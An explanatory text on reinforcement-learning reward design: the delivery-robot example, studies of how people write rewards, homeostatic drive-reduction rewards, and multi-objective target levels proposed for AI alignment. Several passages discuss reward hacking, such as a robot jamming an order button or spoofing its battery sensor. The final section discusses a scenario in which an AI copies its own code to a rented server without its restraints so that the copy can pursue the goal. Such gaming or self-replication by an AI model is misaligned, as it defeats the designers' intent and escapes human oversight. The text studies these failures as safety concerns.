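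The drawback of the substitute is that it makes an instrumental goal part of the final one. Under the eat-only reward, water is purely instrumental, as charging is for the delivery robot, but the best reward gives not being thirsty a little value of its own. This helps as long as that value is small. We can calculate the same effect for the delivery robot. Suppose the designer adds a bonus b for each step that ends with a full battery, to teach the robot to use the charger. With b = 0.5, the best policy recharges after every parcel, so the battery stays between 3 and 4 and the robot still delivers on every other step. Above b = 1, the best policy is to stay on the charger forever. Potential-based shaping rules this out, but the searched rewards have no such guarantee.

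### Experts write rewards for the same world

Booth and colleagues gave 30 people who knew reinforcement learning an hour to train the best agent they could in the hungry-thirsty world. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and the makers of the ten best agents received a $10 bonus. The word "expert" is slightly too strong for this group, since 17 were doctoral students, seven were undergraduates, and passing a course that covered the subject in depth was enough to qualify. The first 12 participants struggled on a 6 × 6 grid, so the rest used a 4 × 4 grid.

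To check a reward, Booth and colleagues calculated its best policy without any learning and counted how often an agent following that policy ate. A reward was valid if the agent ate as much as it would under the best policy for the eat-only reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were valid when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of the participants submitted a reward whose best policy fails at the task in some layouts, and a better learning algorithm would not have helped them.

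The usual mistake was to rate how good each state was. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and deserved 1, that being both was worst and deserved −1, and that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. The reward was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1.0 |

This reward ranks the states sensibly enough, but the agent maximises the sum of rewards, so its best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. If the food and water are in opposite corners of the small grid, nine steps apart, a visit to the food earns roughly 10, because thirst returns after about ten steps on average, and the thirsty walk back loses 9. An agent that stays at the water collects 0.3 on most steps. About 83% of the participants rated states this way, and only 30% remarked that rewards add up over time.

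Nearly all participants (97%) also added rewards for something other than eating, although every algorithm they could choose was able to learn from the eat-only reward. That reward had done badly in the earlier result, but with a different world and different algorithms. In a separate comparison of 107 valid rewards that participants had written, the eat-only reward worked best for two newer algorithms, PPO and A2C, which didn't need the extra terms that had helped the earlier learner.

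### What this means for tuning

A designer who tunes a reward by trial and error fits it to one learner with one set of settings. Booth and colleagues measured how well such a reward transfers. They let each of the four numbers take nine values, removed the combinations that obviously reward staying at the water, and trained Q-learning agents on the remaining 5,196 rewards, ten times each. They ranked the rewards by how much the agents ate during training, then repeated the training and ranking with other settings.

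The experimenters compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The correlation was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates, so how well a reward worked with one setting was almost no help in predicting how well it would work with the other. Across algorithms, the correlations for the 107 handwritten rewards ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one of these rewards, agents averaged 232,055 steps without hunger using an algorithm called DDQN and 107 using A2C. In a repeat with 30 runs, the gap was smaller but still large.

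These correlations probably overstate the problem, because averages over ten runs are noisy and noise pushes a correlation towards 0. Changing the discount factor γ can also change which policy is best, as it does for the delivery robot at 0.618. A reward that fails at a new γ may do so because it now defines a different goal, and not just because the agent learns the old goal badly from it. The result for learning rates is harder to dismiss, since a learning rate has no effect on which policy is best.

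The participants' own tuning showed the same pattern. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and ended with one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier abandoned a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold for "clearly better" was low, at four more steps without hunger per 200-step episode with any one algorithm. But some losses were far larger, and one participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN for one that scored 1,031.

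Booth and colleagues recommend that designers write two versions of the reward. The first states the task and stays fixed, and the designer uses it to judge the results. The second is a setting of the learning algorithm, like the learning rate, which she can tune freely and should tune again whenever the algorithm changes. Without the first version, a rising score during training may only mean that the agent is getting better at collecting the hints in the second, which is a common route to reward hacking in trained systems.

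The designer can also check a reward before training anything. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for how well a reward agrees with a person's ranking of recorded runs. Without ties, it is the number of pairs that the reward and the person put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total. In their example, a car receives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A 90% chance of a safe trip with a 10% chance of a crash is then worth 4, more than staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. These four options form six pairs, and the reward puts one of them in the opposite order, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

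Muslimani and colleagues tested the score on 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two rewards for the hungry-thirsty world. They chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the score and 93 to 95% of the time with it. The test favoured the score, because the "expert" ranking behind it came directly from the number of steps without hunger. A real designer has to rank the runs herself, and the comparison didn't count the time that takes.

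*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, harder test. Eleven practitioners with advanced degrees set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander, to match the preferences of a person who had compared 148 pairs of recorded landings. Six of them saw the score, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who didn't see it. The uncertainty is large because the groups were small (the standard errors are close to 20 percentage points). The work was tedious for both groups, with an average of 44 weight adjustments for those who saw the score and 50 for those who didn't.

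A ranking of recorded runs can only expose mistakes that show up in those runs, and the experts' rewards often failed in layouts the experts had not considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead changes how the agent interprets its reward. The agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, given the situations she had in mind when she wrote it. It infers which goals she could have meant, and it plans cautiously in unfamiliar situations because several of those goals remain possible. If the designer had tuned the reward with food and water side by side, such an agent would have grounds to doubt it when they were far apart.

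Tuning also can only choose among the reward functions that the designer's formula allows. The lunar lander study assumes that some setting of the eight weights expresses the task. *Reward function design a starter pack*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, accepts that the best settings of some parameters may be very hard to predict without trial and error. But it argues that for a very capable agent the first problem is to find a family of reward functions that contains any good ones, and that no method of choosing within a family can help if it contains none.

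## Writing a homeostatic reward

To reward a stable condition instead of a task, the designer must first choose which variables to track and what level each should have. For the robot, the only variable is the battery level, and its setpoint is 3.

The usual way to turn such a choice into a reward comes from Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, two neuroscientists who wanted to explain how animals learn to eat, drink and keep warm. They introduced it in 2011 in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, which joined two accounts of behaviour that researchers had mostly kept apart, one in which animals learn to collect reward and another in which they correct departures from a healthy state.

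The recipe has four steps:

1. Write the internal state H as a list of numbers, one for each tracked variable: h₁, h₂ and so on.
2. Write the setpoint H* as a list of target levels: h₁*, h₂* and so on.
3. Define the drive as a distance between the two lists, with exponents n and m that the designer picks:
 D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)
4. Reward each action with the fall in drive. If the action changes the internal state by K, the reward is
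 r = D(H) − D(H + K)

With one variable and both exponents at 1, the robot's drive is D = |level − 3|. Charging from level 1 to level 2 lowers the drive from 2 to 1, which gives a reward of 1. Charging from 3 to 4 raises the drive from 0 to 1, which gives a reward of −1.

Anyone who copies the formula should check the exponents, because they differ between the published versions. Setting m = n = 1 gives the sum of the absolute differences, not the Euclidean (straight-line) distance that Keramati and Gutkin (2014) describe in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. If a robot's battery is 3 units off and its temperature 4, the sum is 7, but the straight-line distance is 5, which requires m = n = 2. The 2011 version is correct on this point but prints the condition on the exponents backwards, as m > n > 2, where the 2014 version has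 n > m > 1. Yoshida and colleagues, in the overview that Gutkin co-wrote, swap the two letters in the formula, so their m > n > 1 is the same condition as the one from 2014.

### What the exponents change

When n > m > 1, the reward has four properties that Keramati and Gutkin also attribute to animals. The table gives a worked example of each for an animal that tracks food and water, with n = 4 and m = 2, so its drive is the square root of hunger⁴ + thirst⁴. In the last column, both exponents are 1.

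| Situation | Reward with n = 4, m = 2 | Reward with n = m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry by 3, eats one unit | 5 | 1 |
| Hungry by 3, eats two units | 8 | 2 |
| Hungry by 2, eats one unit | 3 | 1 |
| Hungry by 2 and thirsty by 2, eats one unit | 1.53 | 1 |
| Hungry by 3, coin flip between no food and two units | 4 on average | 1 on average |

With the higher exponents, a bigger meal earns more reward as long as it doesn't overshoot the setpoint, and the same unit of food earns more when the animal is hungrier. Thirst roughly halves the reward for food, although eating doesn't reduce thirst. The animal also prefers one certain unit, which earns a reward of 5, to a coin flip between none and two. With both exponents at 1, only the effect of meal size remains.

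For a single need, the drive is the deviation raised to the power n/m. If n is greater than m, the curve gets steeper further from the setpoint, so the first unit of food reduces the drive most and each later unit reduces it less. This produces the effects of hunger and risk. If m were greater than n, as printed in 2011, a hungrier animal would value food less. With n = 3 and m = 4, for example, a unit of food would earn 0.60 at a hunger of 3 and 0.68 at a hunger of 2. Needs compete because m is greater than 1. The root flattens as the total under it grows, so a change in hunger changes the drive less when thirst is large.

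They match the effects of meal size, hunger and competing needs to published animal experiments. For instance, rats work harder when the portion of food is larger or when they have gone longer without eating, and a calcium shortage lowers an animal's appetite for phosphorus. For risk aversion, they cite only a textbook result from economics and add their own simulation. This is modest support, because the two free exponents only have to fit the direction of the four effects, not their size.

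A designer can choose the exponents for engineering reasons instead. A high n lets the worst variable dominate, which suits a robot with a nearly empty battery and a slightly warm motor. She can also count only shortages. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* proposes this because a sated animal wouldn't deliberately bring itself back to the edge of hunger. A robot at level 4 would then have no reason to run its battery down to 3. This is sensible if a full battery does no harm, but it doesn't suit motor temperature, which can be too high as well as too low.

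### Why the agent has to observe its own state

Since the reward for charging depends on the battery level, the agent has to observe that level. Suppose it observed only its position and arrived at the charger at level 2 as often as at level 3. Charging would earn a reward of 1 on half of those arrivals and −1 on the other half, so the learning algorithm would estimate the immediate value of charging at about 0, and the agent couldn't learn when to charge.

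Keramati and Gutkin therefore have the agent learn over every combination of internal and external state. The number of combinations grows quickly. Five battery levels and 100 positions make 500 states, and three more variables with five levels each make 62,500. They concede that learning over so many states becomes practically impossible, and they suggest approximations that use regularities in how the states change. For example, the robot's next position doesn't depend on its motor's temperature. Later experiments use neural networks to make the approximation.

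Animals have a similar difficulty with habits. An animal that learns a habit while hungry doesn't automatically adjust it when it is thirsty instead. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain makes a rough correction by multiplying the value of every habit by the new drive divided by the old one. If the drive has doubled, every habit becomes twice as strong, including those that lead to food the animal no longer needs. The correction is exact only if all needs have grown or shrunk by the same factor. A robot whose learned values don't take its internal state into account could do no better than this correction.

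### More reward means less deviation

The main result of the theory is that an agent that collects as much of this reward as possible also keeps its deviations as small as possible, with earlier deviations counting more. Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive after one step, and so on. The return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

D₀ appears once. D₁ appears as −D₁ and again as +γD₁, which together make −(1 − γ)D₁. Likewise, the two terms in D₂ make −(1 − γ)γD₂. Collecting all the terms this way gives

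return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The policy can't change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so the return goes up exactly when the discounted sum of later deviations goes down. For the robot at level 1, D₀ is 2. If it charges twice and then rests, its later deviations are 1, 0, 0 and so on, and its return is 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. If it rests forever, its deviations stay at 2, their discounted sum is 20, and its return is 2 − 0.1 × 20 = 0.

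Keramati and Gutkin's proof covers only paths that end at the setpoint, but the sum above holds for any path if the drive is bounded, which it is for any real battery. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) proves the same result for an agent that acts in continuous time. There, the natural logarithm of γ replaces −(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 the two are close, at −0.105 and −0.1.

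At γ = 1, the return is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so deviations in between don't affect it. The robot could rest at level 1 for a thousand steps before charging, or swing between 1 and 4 all day, without lowering its return, as long as it finished at 3.

Keramati and Gutkin take this as an explanation of why animals discount the future: without discounting, seeking reward would not keep them healthy. But this depends on defining the reward as a difference. If the reward were simply −D, an agent that weighed every step of a fixed-length day equally would still go to the setpoint and stay there. Keramati and Gutkin give the example of someone on a one-hour hill walk who wants to keep the sum of their heights low, and say that with equal weights this sum depends only on the start and the finish. The sum of the walker's climbs and descents does depend only on those two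 points, but the sum of the heights also depends on the route, because time spent in the valley lowers it.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* derives the same reward from a different objective. It treats the setpoint as a target for a running total and scores the agent by how far the total ends up from it. To handle discounting, it multiplies any remaining deviation by 1/γ at each step, so a need grows while the agent ignores it. A general method for turning such targets into step-by-step rewards then gives the fall in drive as the reward at each step. A designer could use this version for a total that must be right by the end of a shift, but it doesn't suit a temperature that must stay right throughout.

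### Drive reduction and shaping

The fall in drive closely resembles potential-based shaping, which adds reward without changing the ranking of policies. If the potential is minus the drive, the shaping reward is D_t − γD_{t+1}, where D_t is the drive before the step and D_{t+1} is the drive after it. The homeostatic reward is D_t − D_{t+1}. The only difference is the factor γ, which determines whether the agent has a goal. The table gives the robot's return from level 1 under each reward.

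| Behaviour from level 1 | Fall in drive | Pure shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Charge twice, then rest | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Rest for ten steps, then charge twice | 0.66 | 2.0 |
| Rest forever | 0 | 2.0 |

Under pure shaping, resting earns 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2 at every step, for a discounted total of 2.0. Charging earns 1.1 and then, after discounting, another 0.9, which is also 2.0. Every endless run has a return equal to the starting drive, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another.

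Splitting the homeostatic reward in two shows where its goal comes from:

D_t − D_{t+1} = (D_t − γD_{t+1}) − (1 − γ)D_{t+1}

The bracketed term is pure shaping. The remaining term penalizes the agent by a fraction 1 − γ of the deviation left after the step, and this small penalty is the whole goal. The shaping is still useful because it gives the agent immediate feedback on whether an action helped. Yoshida and colleagues mention the link to shaping in their overview.

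A designer can easily remove the goal by accident. If she passes the drive to ready-made shaping code, or assumes the missing γ is a mistake and puts it back, the program will still run and the robot will still receive rewards for charging. But those rewards won't favour any policy in the long run. The goal also gets weaker as γ approaches 1, and at γ = 0.99 the penalty is only 1% of the remaining deviation.

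### Scoring a breakdown

Instead of rewarding the fall in drive, the designer might penalise the robot's deviation directly, with a reward of −D at the next state. In an endless run, the two rewards rank policies in exactly the same order. But the robot's run can end, so its behaviour depends on how the code scores level 0.

Suppose the robot is at level 1 and its charger is broken. If it rests, its deviation stays at 2 and its return is −2 × 10 = −20. If it makes one more delivery, it runs flat with a deviation of 3. By the usual convention, the episode ends there and all later rewards are 0, so the return is −3. The best policy is therefore to run flat, because that stops the penalties soonest. If the code instead keeps counting the deviation of 3 forever, the return from running flat is −30, and resting is better.

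| Reward | Rest forever at level 1 | Run flat |
|---|---|---|
| −D, and the episode ends at level 0 | −20 | −3 |
| −D, and the deviation counts forever | −20 | −30 |
| 3 − D, and the episode ends at level 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Fall in drive, and the episode ends at level 0 | 0 | −1 |

The problem stays hidden while the charger works normally, because recovering from level 1 then brings a penalty of only 1, so the robot charges. A slow charger is enough to expose it. If raising the battery by one level takes two steps, the penalty for recovering is 3.71, and running flat is again the better choice.

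The designer can fix this by adding a constant to every reward. If the constant is 3, the robot earns 3 at the setpoint and still earns 1 per step at level 1, so it gains by staying in operation. Any constant above about 1.89 is enough in this case. A constant has no effect on the ranking in endless runs, but here it determines whether the robot survives. A one-time penalty for running flat also works if it is larger than 17. The penalty has to be larger when γ is higher. At γ = 0.99, resting would have a return of −200, so the penalty would have to be larger than 197.

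Rewarding the fall in drive avoids the problem without an extra term. If the robot stayed frozen at its last deviation instead of ending the episode, its drive would never change again, so its later rewards would all be 0. Ending the episode therefore earns the same total reward as staying at that deviation forever. A programmer would remove this protection by setting the drive at battery level 0 to zero, following the rule that a final state must have zero potential. Running flat would then lower the drive from 2 to 0 and earn the robot 2.

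A reward based on the reduction in drive also doesn't penalise breakdowns that leave the tracked variables unchanged. If the robot falls down a staircase and breaks with its battery at level 3, its deviation stays at 0 forever, which is the best possible score. A designer who wants the robot to avoid stairs has to track a variable that a fall would change, or penalise falls separately.

### How simulated agents behave

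Most of the evidence for the theory comes from simulations, which researchers compare with results from real animals. One simulation deals with ethanol, which lowers body temperature. In the original experiment, rats received an ethanol injection after the same cue every day. Their temperature dropped sharply on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the rats received the cue without the ethanol and their temperature rose above normal, apparently because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

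In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent observes the cue and either starts a warming response or does nothing. Ethanol follows an hour later in both cases, and the agent's reward is the discounted fall in drive over 24 hours. On average over 500 simulated agents, the warming response became more common with training and the temperature drop shrank. When the cue came without ethanol, the temperature overshot, as it did in the rats. But the agents had only two options, and the experimenters supplied the temperature curve for each. The simulation therefore shows that the reward favours preparing for the drop, not that an animal could discover the response among everything else it might do.

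Whether an agent should prepare also depends on the exponents. Keramati and Gutkin consider a case where a cue signals cold and the animal can shiver beforehand. If shivering first raises its temperature by k degrees, the cold then lowers it by 4, and it afterwards returns to normal, the animal should choose the k that minimises D(k) + γD(4 − k). With a squared drive and γ = 0.9, the total is 14.4 without shivering, 7.6 with k = 2 and 16 with k = 4, so the best response is to offset a little under half of the drop. They derive exactly half for discount factors close to 1. With both exponents at 1, the totals are 3.6, 3.8 and 4, so the best response is not to shiver. A designer who wants a robot to prepare for trouble like this needs a drive that grows faster than linearly with the deviation.

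An agent that learns by trial and error might also damage itself before it learns what to avoid. Keramati and Gutkin tested this with an agent that could raise or lower one variable by one unit per trial. The variable started 30 units from the setpoint, and the agent didn't know what effect its actions would have. In a million trials, the variable never went more than 40 units from the setpoint. Among 100,000 such agents run for 1,500 trials, the largest deviation was 61 units. Long runs away from the setpoint were rare because each step away was punished, which made another less likely.

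This result depends on danger being many small steps away. An untrained delivery robot at level 1 that picks one of its three actions at random has a one in three chance of running flat on the next step. It can't first learn from a milder version of the same mistake.

#### Balancing two nutrients

Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) gave the theory a harder test in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*. They simulated a four-legged animal with eight motorised joints in a walled arena with ten red and ten blue food balls. Each colour supplied a different nutrient, and eating a ball raised the level of its nutrient by 0.1. Both levels fell by 0.00015 every 0.05-second time step, so one ball replaced about 33 seconds of use. Both setpoints were 0. The reward was 100 times the fall in the squared distance from the setpoints, minus small penalties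 for tilting the body and using the motors.

The animal received no reward for walking or approaching food, but after up to 150 million steps of training, it walked to the food and tended to choose the nutrient it lacked. An episode ended in "death" if either nutrient left the range from −1 to 1. The reward had no separate term for dying and didn't need one, because a reward based on the fall in drive already counts an ending as a permanent deviation.

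Biologists who study nutrition often give animals a single food with the wrong balance of nutrients. The animal must then eat too much of one nutrient, too little of another, or some of each. To imitate this, Yoshida and colleagues gave every ball the same mixture regardless of its colour, then varied the mixture, running 20 sessions of 8,000 steps for each one. The agents reproduced three kinds of compromise that biologists had measured in locusts, depending on the simulated metabolism. For example, when the body could use a surplus of one nutrient to cover a shortage of the other, agents missed both targets by about the same amount.

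They then went back to a metabolism in which the nutrients couldn't replace each other and varied the weights on the two deviations from 1:1 to 16:1 in favour of blue. As the weight on blue increased, agents let the red level stray further from its setpoint and came closer to eating like an animal that ignores red altogether. Setpoints alone therefore don't determine what an agent does when it can't reach them all. The designer still has to decide how to weigh the needs against each other, just as she would with parcels and rescues.

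The averages include only sessions in which the agent survived all 8,000 steps, and in the weighting experiment Yoshida and colleagues left out conditions with too few survivors. This probably makes the agents look more successful than they were. Some agents also kept a habit from training that no longer worked. In some tests the blue balls contained mostly the red nutrient, but these agents still collected them when they were short of the blue nutrient, so they built up a growing surplus of red.

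#### A body that never stands still

Laurencon and colleagues objected that in the original theory, the internal state stays fixed while the agent does nothing. Such an agent can reach its setpoint once and then stop acting. The delivery robot has the same weakness, because resting uses no charge. In Laurencon and colleagues' continuous-time version, the body keeps using up its resources, so the agent has to keep replenishing them.

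In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) ran this version with one agent in a square arena containing two resources in fixed places. The setpoints were 1 and 2. The agent could walk, run, eat and sleep, and fatigue sometimes forced it to rest. It trained one neural network to predict how its body and position would change, and another to estimate its future deviations from the setpoints. About 30% of its actions were exploratory.

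The agent started with very little of either resource, and both levels fell below zero while it explored. It was nearing the first setpoint by 6,000 iterations and the second by 8,000. By 14,000, its behaviour had levelled off and it walked straight to whichever resource it needed.

This shows that the approach can work, but not how reliably. Laurencon and colleagues tested only one agent, didn't compare it with any other method, and judged success mainly from graphs. A bigger problem is that the agent's nutrient levels went negative, which is impossible in a real body. The run continued anyway, so the agent survived a period of learning that would have killed an animal. The agents in the nutrition study could die, so that study is the better guide to a robot whose battery can run out.

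### Objections and replies

The theory takes the setpoints as given. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution set both these and the exponents. In their formula, the probability that a healthy animal is in a given state is proportional to e^(−D), so states with a high drive are rare. With D = |level − 3|, the robot would spend 52% of its time at level 3, 19% at each of levels 2 and 4, 7% at level 1 and 3% at level 0. In principle, a designer could calculate a drive from records of how much time robots that run well spend at each level, but the drive would also reflect those robots' bad habits.

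Some researchers doubt that bodies have setpoints. They argue that body weight, for instance, may settle where opposing influences balance, as a lake's water level settles where inflow equals outflow. Keramati and Gutkin reply that a drive that is lowest at the balance point can still describe such a system. This keeps the formula usable, but a drive fitted to wherever the body settles can't explain why it settles there. The dispute matters less for robots because their designers choose the setpoints.

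Clark Hull's older theory of drive reduction had trouble explaining why animals eat before they are hungry or shiver before they are cold, since these actions at first increase the deviation from the setpoint. Reinforcement learning can explain them because the agent maximises a sum of future rewards, so it can accept a small loss now to avoid a larger one later. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of fever in their overview. Body temperature rises for a while, which helps the body fight an infection and return to normal. A rival account, allostasis, explains such behaviour by saying that the setpoint moves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin expect animals to be able to learn arbitrary preparations, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold, whereas they read allostasis as allowing only reflexes.

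Food delivered straight into the bloodstream is another problem for a homeostatic reward, because it reduces the need for food just as a meal does, but animals don't find it rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates the food's effect from taste and smell and calculates the reward from that estimate, without waiting for digestion. They tested this by simulating an experiment with thirsty animals that had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key gave water by mouth to one group and directly into the stomach to the other. Only the group that got water by mouth started pecking the yellow key. When other animals received water by both routes, they stopped after the same total amount, whichever way it arrived. The simulated agents behaved the same way, because their reward depended on the water they tasted, while their thirst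 depended on the water they received.

Robots also calculate rewards from estimates, since a program can only read the battery level through a sensor. Keramati and Gutkin stress that their main result holds only while the estimates are right on average. They use this to explain why animals like saccharin, which tastes nourishing but contains no energy. A robot would have the same problem if its charger raised the battery reading without adding any charge, and its designer would call this reward hacking.

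Overeating is harder to explain, because animals go on eating very tasty food after they have met their needs. Keramati and Gutkin account for this by adding a bonus T for tasty food, which doesn't depend on the drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

With a squared drive, the bonus has the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/(2K), where K is the amount of nutrient in a portion. In their simulation, agents that started 50 units below the setpoint ate ordinary food until they reached it, but with tasty food they settled above it. Given both foods, they preferred the tasty one. The formula fits this behaviour only because it includes a reward that doesn't come from meeting a need. The bonus also shows how easily another reward can disrupt a homeostatic one. If a designer using a squared drive added a reward of 2 for each unit of charge, to encourage the robot to use the charger, the robot would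 get exactly the same reward for charging as it would with a setpoint of 4.

Keramati and Gutkin leave open how to treat rewards that no bodily system regulates, such as company or novelty. Parcels belong in this group, because delivering one only drains the robot's battery. With the drive |level − 3| as its only reward, a robot that starts full delivers one parcel to bring its battery down to 3 and then rests forever, while one that starts at any lower level never delivers anything.

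## Choosing between a task reward and a homeostatic one

When the robot earns one point per parcel, it works without pause but lets its battery hover between levels 1 and 2. If it is rewarded instead for keeping the battery near level 3, it does so but hardly ever delivers. The designer wants a busy robot with some charge to spare, so she tries adding the two rewards.

### Adding the two rewards

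Let each parcel earn w points, and subtract the distance between the setpoint and the battery level after the step:

r = w × parcels delivered − |level − 3|

The best policy now depends on w. The table gives the returns of three policies for a robot that starts at level 3, with γ = 0.9.

| Behaviour from level 3 | w = 0.5 | w = 10 | w = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest forever | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deliver at 3, charge at 2 | −2.63 | 47.37 | 152.63 |
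| Deliver at 3 and 2, charge at 1 | −11.87 | 42.63 | 157.37 |

When w is below 1, the robot rests and never works, because a delivery moves the battery one level off the setpoint and the penalty for that is larger than the reward for the delivery. When w is between 1 and 20, the robot works near the setpoint. When w is above 20, it drains the battery to level 1 and then alternates between levels 1 and 2 forever, as it did when the reward didn't include the battery.

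The threshold of 20 comes from comparing the two working patterns that start at level 2. Both deliver on every other step. The low pattern delivers before charging, so each parcel comes one step earlier, which adds w − 0.9w = 0.1w per round. But the low pattern passes through level 1, where the deviation is 2, while the high pattern passes through level 3, where it is 0. The low pattern therefore earns more reward when 0.1w is greater than 2, or w is greater than 20. It delivers only 51 parcels instead of 50 in the first 100 steps, and the robot spends half its time one delivery away from a rescue.

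Squaring the deviation raises the penalty at level 1 from 2 to 4, which moves the upper threshold to 40. The lower threshold stays at 1 because 1 squared is 1.

The robot behaves identically at w = 2 and w = 19, although the second weight is almost ten times the first, but it behaves differently at w = 21. People who read the weight as a measure of how much a parcel matters can therefore mispredict what the robot will do. The thresholds where its behaviour changes also depend on the discount factor and the charger. The upper threshold is 2/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 it is 200. With a charger that takes two steps per level, the robot works near the setpoint only for weights between about 1.1 and 14.7. The designer should pick a weight well inside the range and recalculate the range whenever she changes the charger or the discount factor.

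With the combined reward, the robot always has more to earn at any weight w above 1, because another parcel is always waiting. If she wants a robot that finishes, she has to set a target for the parcels too.

### Several objectives, each with a target

Some people who work on AI safety recommend target levels for nearly everything an AI system pursues. The fullest statement comes from Pihlakas and Three Laws (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, a post by Roland Pihlakas, whose safety tests came up earlier, and a co-author listed as Three Laws. It proposes a reward of this form:

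reward = −[w₁ × (target₁ − actual₁)² + w₂ × (target₂ − actual₂)² + …]

Squaring the distances makes one large failure worse than several small ones. With equal weights, two objectives that are each 2 off target give a total penalty of 8, while one that is 4 off gives 16 even if the other is exactly on target. With absolute distances, the penalty would be 4 in both cases. Pihlakas wants this because real needs don't substitute for each other. A double helping of food, for example, doesn't relieve thirst. A plain weighted sum of open-ended objectives tends to push the agent towards whichever is easiest to increase.

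He expects three safety benefits. An agent that has met all its targets rests instead of looking for further improvements. It has less at stake in any one objective, because taking one to an extreme would push the others off target. It also accepts correction, because it has little reason to stop people from giving it new targets.

The delivery robot example shows the first benefit. Suppose the designer adds the number of undelivered orders to the robot's state and sets two equally weighted targets: zero undelivered orders and a battery level of 3. The robot starts with a battery level of 3 and two undelivered orders.

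| Plan | Return |
|---|---|
| Deliver, charge, deliver, charge, then rest | −3.71 |
| Deliver, deliver, charge, charge, then rest | −6.41 |
| Rest forever | −40 |

The first plan is best, so the robot does the job, keeps its battery near the setpoint while it works, and then stops. It starts again when a new order arrives. This is closer to what she wanted than anything she has tried so far, and she didn't have to search for a weight. But the robot could also keep the number of undelivered orders at zero by jamming the order button, if it were able to.

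Pihlakas lists several difficulties himself. One is that an agent that always served its most neglected need would go back and forth between food and water and spend most of its time walking. This is less of a problem for an agent that maximises a return, because the return already reflects the time lost in walking.

Unreachable targets are a more serious problem. With a squared penalty, reducing a deviation from 10 to 9 lowers the penalty by 100 − 81 = 19 points per step, while reducing one from 1 to 0 lowers it by only 1 point. The agent can therefore put all its effort into an objective it cannot reach and neglect the ones it could meet. Pihlakas says that the agent would sometimes have to abandon an objective, but he gives no rule for when. Meeting a target also lets the agent rest only as long as the target stays met. A person's need for novelty, for example, may be satisfied today and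 return tomorrow, so an agent that serves it is never permanently finished.

Pihlakas also applies the idea of "enough" to safety measures, because an AI system with an unlimited duty to check that it had done no harm might use all its resources on checking. But he considers giving rules such as "don't kill humans" absolute priority. The two ideas are hard to combine in one reward, since absolute priorities break the continuity condition. The post reports no experiments on these ideas, but it cites practical experience with workforce-planning software that, by his account, has balanced objectives in this way for 15 years. He and his colleagues later tested whether language models keep to target levels when asked to.

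### The tireless helper

One commenter on the post objected that a moderate agent may build an immoderate one. An AI system might want exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and find every thought and action slightly unpleasant. It wouldn't build a fortress around the bin, because that is too much work. But it could rent a server, copy its code there without the part that makes effort unpleasant, and let the copy guard the paperclips. The commenter argued that giving the system other objectives doesn't help, because it can pursue those while the copy builds the fortress.

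The objection works because the agent can never be certain that a target is met. Suppose that at each step there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the bin is one paperclip short. With a squared penalty, the expected penalty is 0.0001 per step, which gives a discounted total over an endless run of 0.001 at γ = 0.9 and 0.1 at γ = 0.999. Making a helper that removes the risk is worthwhile if the effort penalty for making it is below that total. If the agent had to guard the bin itself, a modest penalty for effort would outweigh these small gains. With a helper, the agent is penalized once for making it and not for the work the helper does afterwards.

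Pihlakas granted that this could happen. He claimed only that target levels are necessary for a safe system, and said other safeguards would also be needed. But he disputed that making the helper has no downside for its maker. He argued that the maker is responsible for what the helper does, so any harm the helper causes to the maker's other objectives counts against the maker. A well-built helper would also get diminishing returns from building walls and move on to something else. And whoever ordered 100 paperclips probably means to collect them, so the number doesn't need to stay at 100.

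The last point is good advice for writing the objective, because a reward for having delivered 100 paperclips gives the agent no reason to guard them afterwards. The other points depend on what the reward counts, since legal penalties and side effects restrain an agent only if they lower its reward. If the designer subtracts reward for the electricity that the agent and all its helpers use, the loophole shrinks, but she then has to measure that use reliably. Another commenter thought the design well suited to agents of roughly human ability that can't make many copies of themselves, and it does seem most useful there.

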